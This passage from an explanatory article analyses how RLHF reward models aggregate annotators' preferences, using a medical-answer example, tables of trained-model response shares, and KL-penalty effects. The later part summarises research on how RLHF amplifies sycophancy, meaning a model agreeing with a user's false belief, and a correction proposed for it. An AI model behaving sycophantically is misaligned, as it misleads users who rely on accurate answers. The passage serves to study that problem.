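Hollender and Kraiczy then ask whether better data would help a linear reward model. They describe each comparison as an arrow from one response to the other. If the arrows all have the same length and point in every direction equally often, the fitted reward satisfies unanimity, provided at least two annotators want different things. This holds even for pairs of responses that nobody compared.

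With such data, an annotator's loss depends only on the size of the weights and the angle between the weights and that annotator's preferences. If the fitted weights contradict a direction that everyone likes, the developer could turn them towards that direction, without changing their size, in a way that shrinks the angle for every annotator. That would lower everyone's loss, so the original weights can't have been the best fit.

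Both conditions matter, and Hollender and Kraiczy show that uniform directions alone are not enough if some arrows are longer than others. A developer can at least equalise the lengths by rescaling the differences between features. In the example with E, F, G and H, this raises the weight on warmth to about five times the weight on detail, and H moves above G. But F also moves above E, although two thirds of the annotators prefer E.

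Majority consistency can fail even with uniform data, but Hollender and Kraiczy doubt that developers should want it here. If 51 percent of annotators want one set of weights and 49 percent want another, majority consistency requires the reward model to adopt the first set completely, and to switch to the second if 2 percent of annotators change their minds. Training on uniform data produces a compromise between the two sets. The same choice between counting majorities and averaging support arises for single answers, but here it affects the model's general priorities.

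Real reward models differ greatly from these models. Developers usually train the whole network, so the features change along with the weights. Language models also have thousands of features instead of two, so even a linear reward can fit thousands of responses separately, but preference datasets often contain many more. Hollender and Kraiczy conjecture that the failure extends to deeper networks and to transformers, the type of network behind current language models. Neither paper measures how often a trained reward model contradicts a unanimous preference.

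The unanimous preferences at risk in these examples are between responses with nearly identical features. Ranking them in the wrong order would often do little harm. But two medical answers that differ only in the dose may have almost the same features in a reward model, even when everyone agrees which one is safe.

### How optimisation magnifies small gaps

Under a KL penalty, the effect of a score gap is proportional to $1/\beta$. The table below applies this to the medicine question. In each row, the developer samples comparisons from the starting model, has the same nineteen annotators judge them, fits a Bradley–Terry reward model with unlimited data, and trains with three different penalties. Each cell gives the rounded percentages of direct, balanced and referral answers (A / B / C).

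| Starting model | $\beta = 1$ | $\beta = 0.1$ | $\beta = 0.02$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33 / 33 / 33 | 27 / 38 / 35 | 2 / 66 / 32 | 0 / 97 / 3 |
| 10 / 45 / 45 | 7 / 45 / 47 | 0 / 37 / 63 | 0 / 7 / 93 |

In the first row B scores 0.07 higher than C, and in the second C scores 0.05 higher than B. With the weakest penalty, these differences are enough to make the model give almost all users the balanced answer in one case and the referral in the other.

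A second round of training can switch the model's most frequent response from the balanced answer to the referral. After one round from equal shares with $\beta = 0.1$, the model gives the direct answer 2 percent of the time. If the developer samples new comparisons from this model and fits a new reward model to them, the referral scores about 0.10 higher than the balanced answer. A second round with the same penalty, now measured from the model from the first round, gives the referral 56 percent of the time and the balanced answer 44 percent.

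Optimisation also magnifies errors in the reward model. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive a formula for how training changes the frequency of any trait. They apply it to sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with a user's false belief. If a share $p$ of the starting model's responses have the trait, the share changes by

$$p(1-p)\,\frac{m_1 - m_0}{Z},$$

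where $m_1$ is the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over responses with the trait, $m_0$ is the average over the others, and $Z$ is the average over all responses. A trait becomes more common exactly when $m_1$ exceeds $m_0$. These averages give extra weight to very high scores, especially when $\beta$ is small, so a few responses can decide the outcome.

Suppose the starting model gives balanced answers and referrals equally often. The reward model scores every balanced answer 0.05 and every referral 0, except for 1 percent of referrals that it mistakenly scores 0.2. Balanced answers have the higher average score, as the intended rule requires, and with $\beta = 0.1$ they rise to 61 percent of the trained model's responses. With $\beta = 0.02$ they fall to 5 percent, even though that ranking hasn't changed, and nearly all the other responses are referrals that the reward model misjudges.

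Best-of-N sampling, which generates several responses and shows the user the one with the highest score, has a similar effect. The size of the gaps between scores doesn't affect which response is chosen. If a model gives the three medical answers equally often and the scores follow the Borda order, the best of 16 responses is the balanced answer 99.8 percent of the time.

Shapira and colleagues propose a correction that penalises the trait just enough to stop it from becoming more common, while otherwise changing the trained model as little as possible. It works only for traits the developer has identified in advance. A stronger KL penalty doesn't require identifying traits, but it weakens the effect of every preference, including those that most annotators share. With $\beta = 1$ and equal starting shares, the trained model still gives 27 percent of users the direct answer, which loses to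 both alternatives.
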